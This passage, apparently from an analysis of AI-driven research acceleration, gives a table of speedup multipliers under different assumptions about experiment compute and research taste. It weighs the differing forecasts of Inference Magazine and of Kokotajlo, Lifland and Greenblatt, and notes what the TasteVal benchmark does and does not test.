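| The ceiling is 2 | 1.3 times |
| The ceiling is 200 | 5.5 times |
| AI workers take half the experiment compute | 1.9 times |
| Experiment compute grows tenfold | 8.2 times |
| Taste rises from the median to the 99.9th percentile | 9.9 times |

Changing λ within the range usually found for human research affects the speedup less than changing research taste or experiment compute. This explains much of the disagreement. Inference Magazine expects little speedup from AI researchers whose ideas are only as good as the best people's, because chips would still limit the experiments. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt get a speedup of 20 to 25 times by assuming that every copy is as good as the best human researcher and that abundant labour gets much more out of each chip.

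TasteVal supports the second view for problems with a clear score, where the best model already uses experiments more efficiently than the experts. It doesn't test how well models choose problems. If people still had to make that choice, copies could finish each project sooner, but a company that chose the wrong projects would gain much less than 9.9 times.
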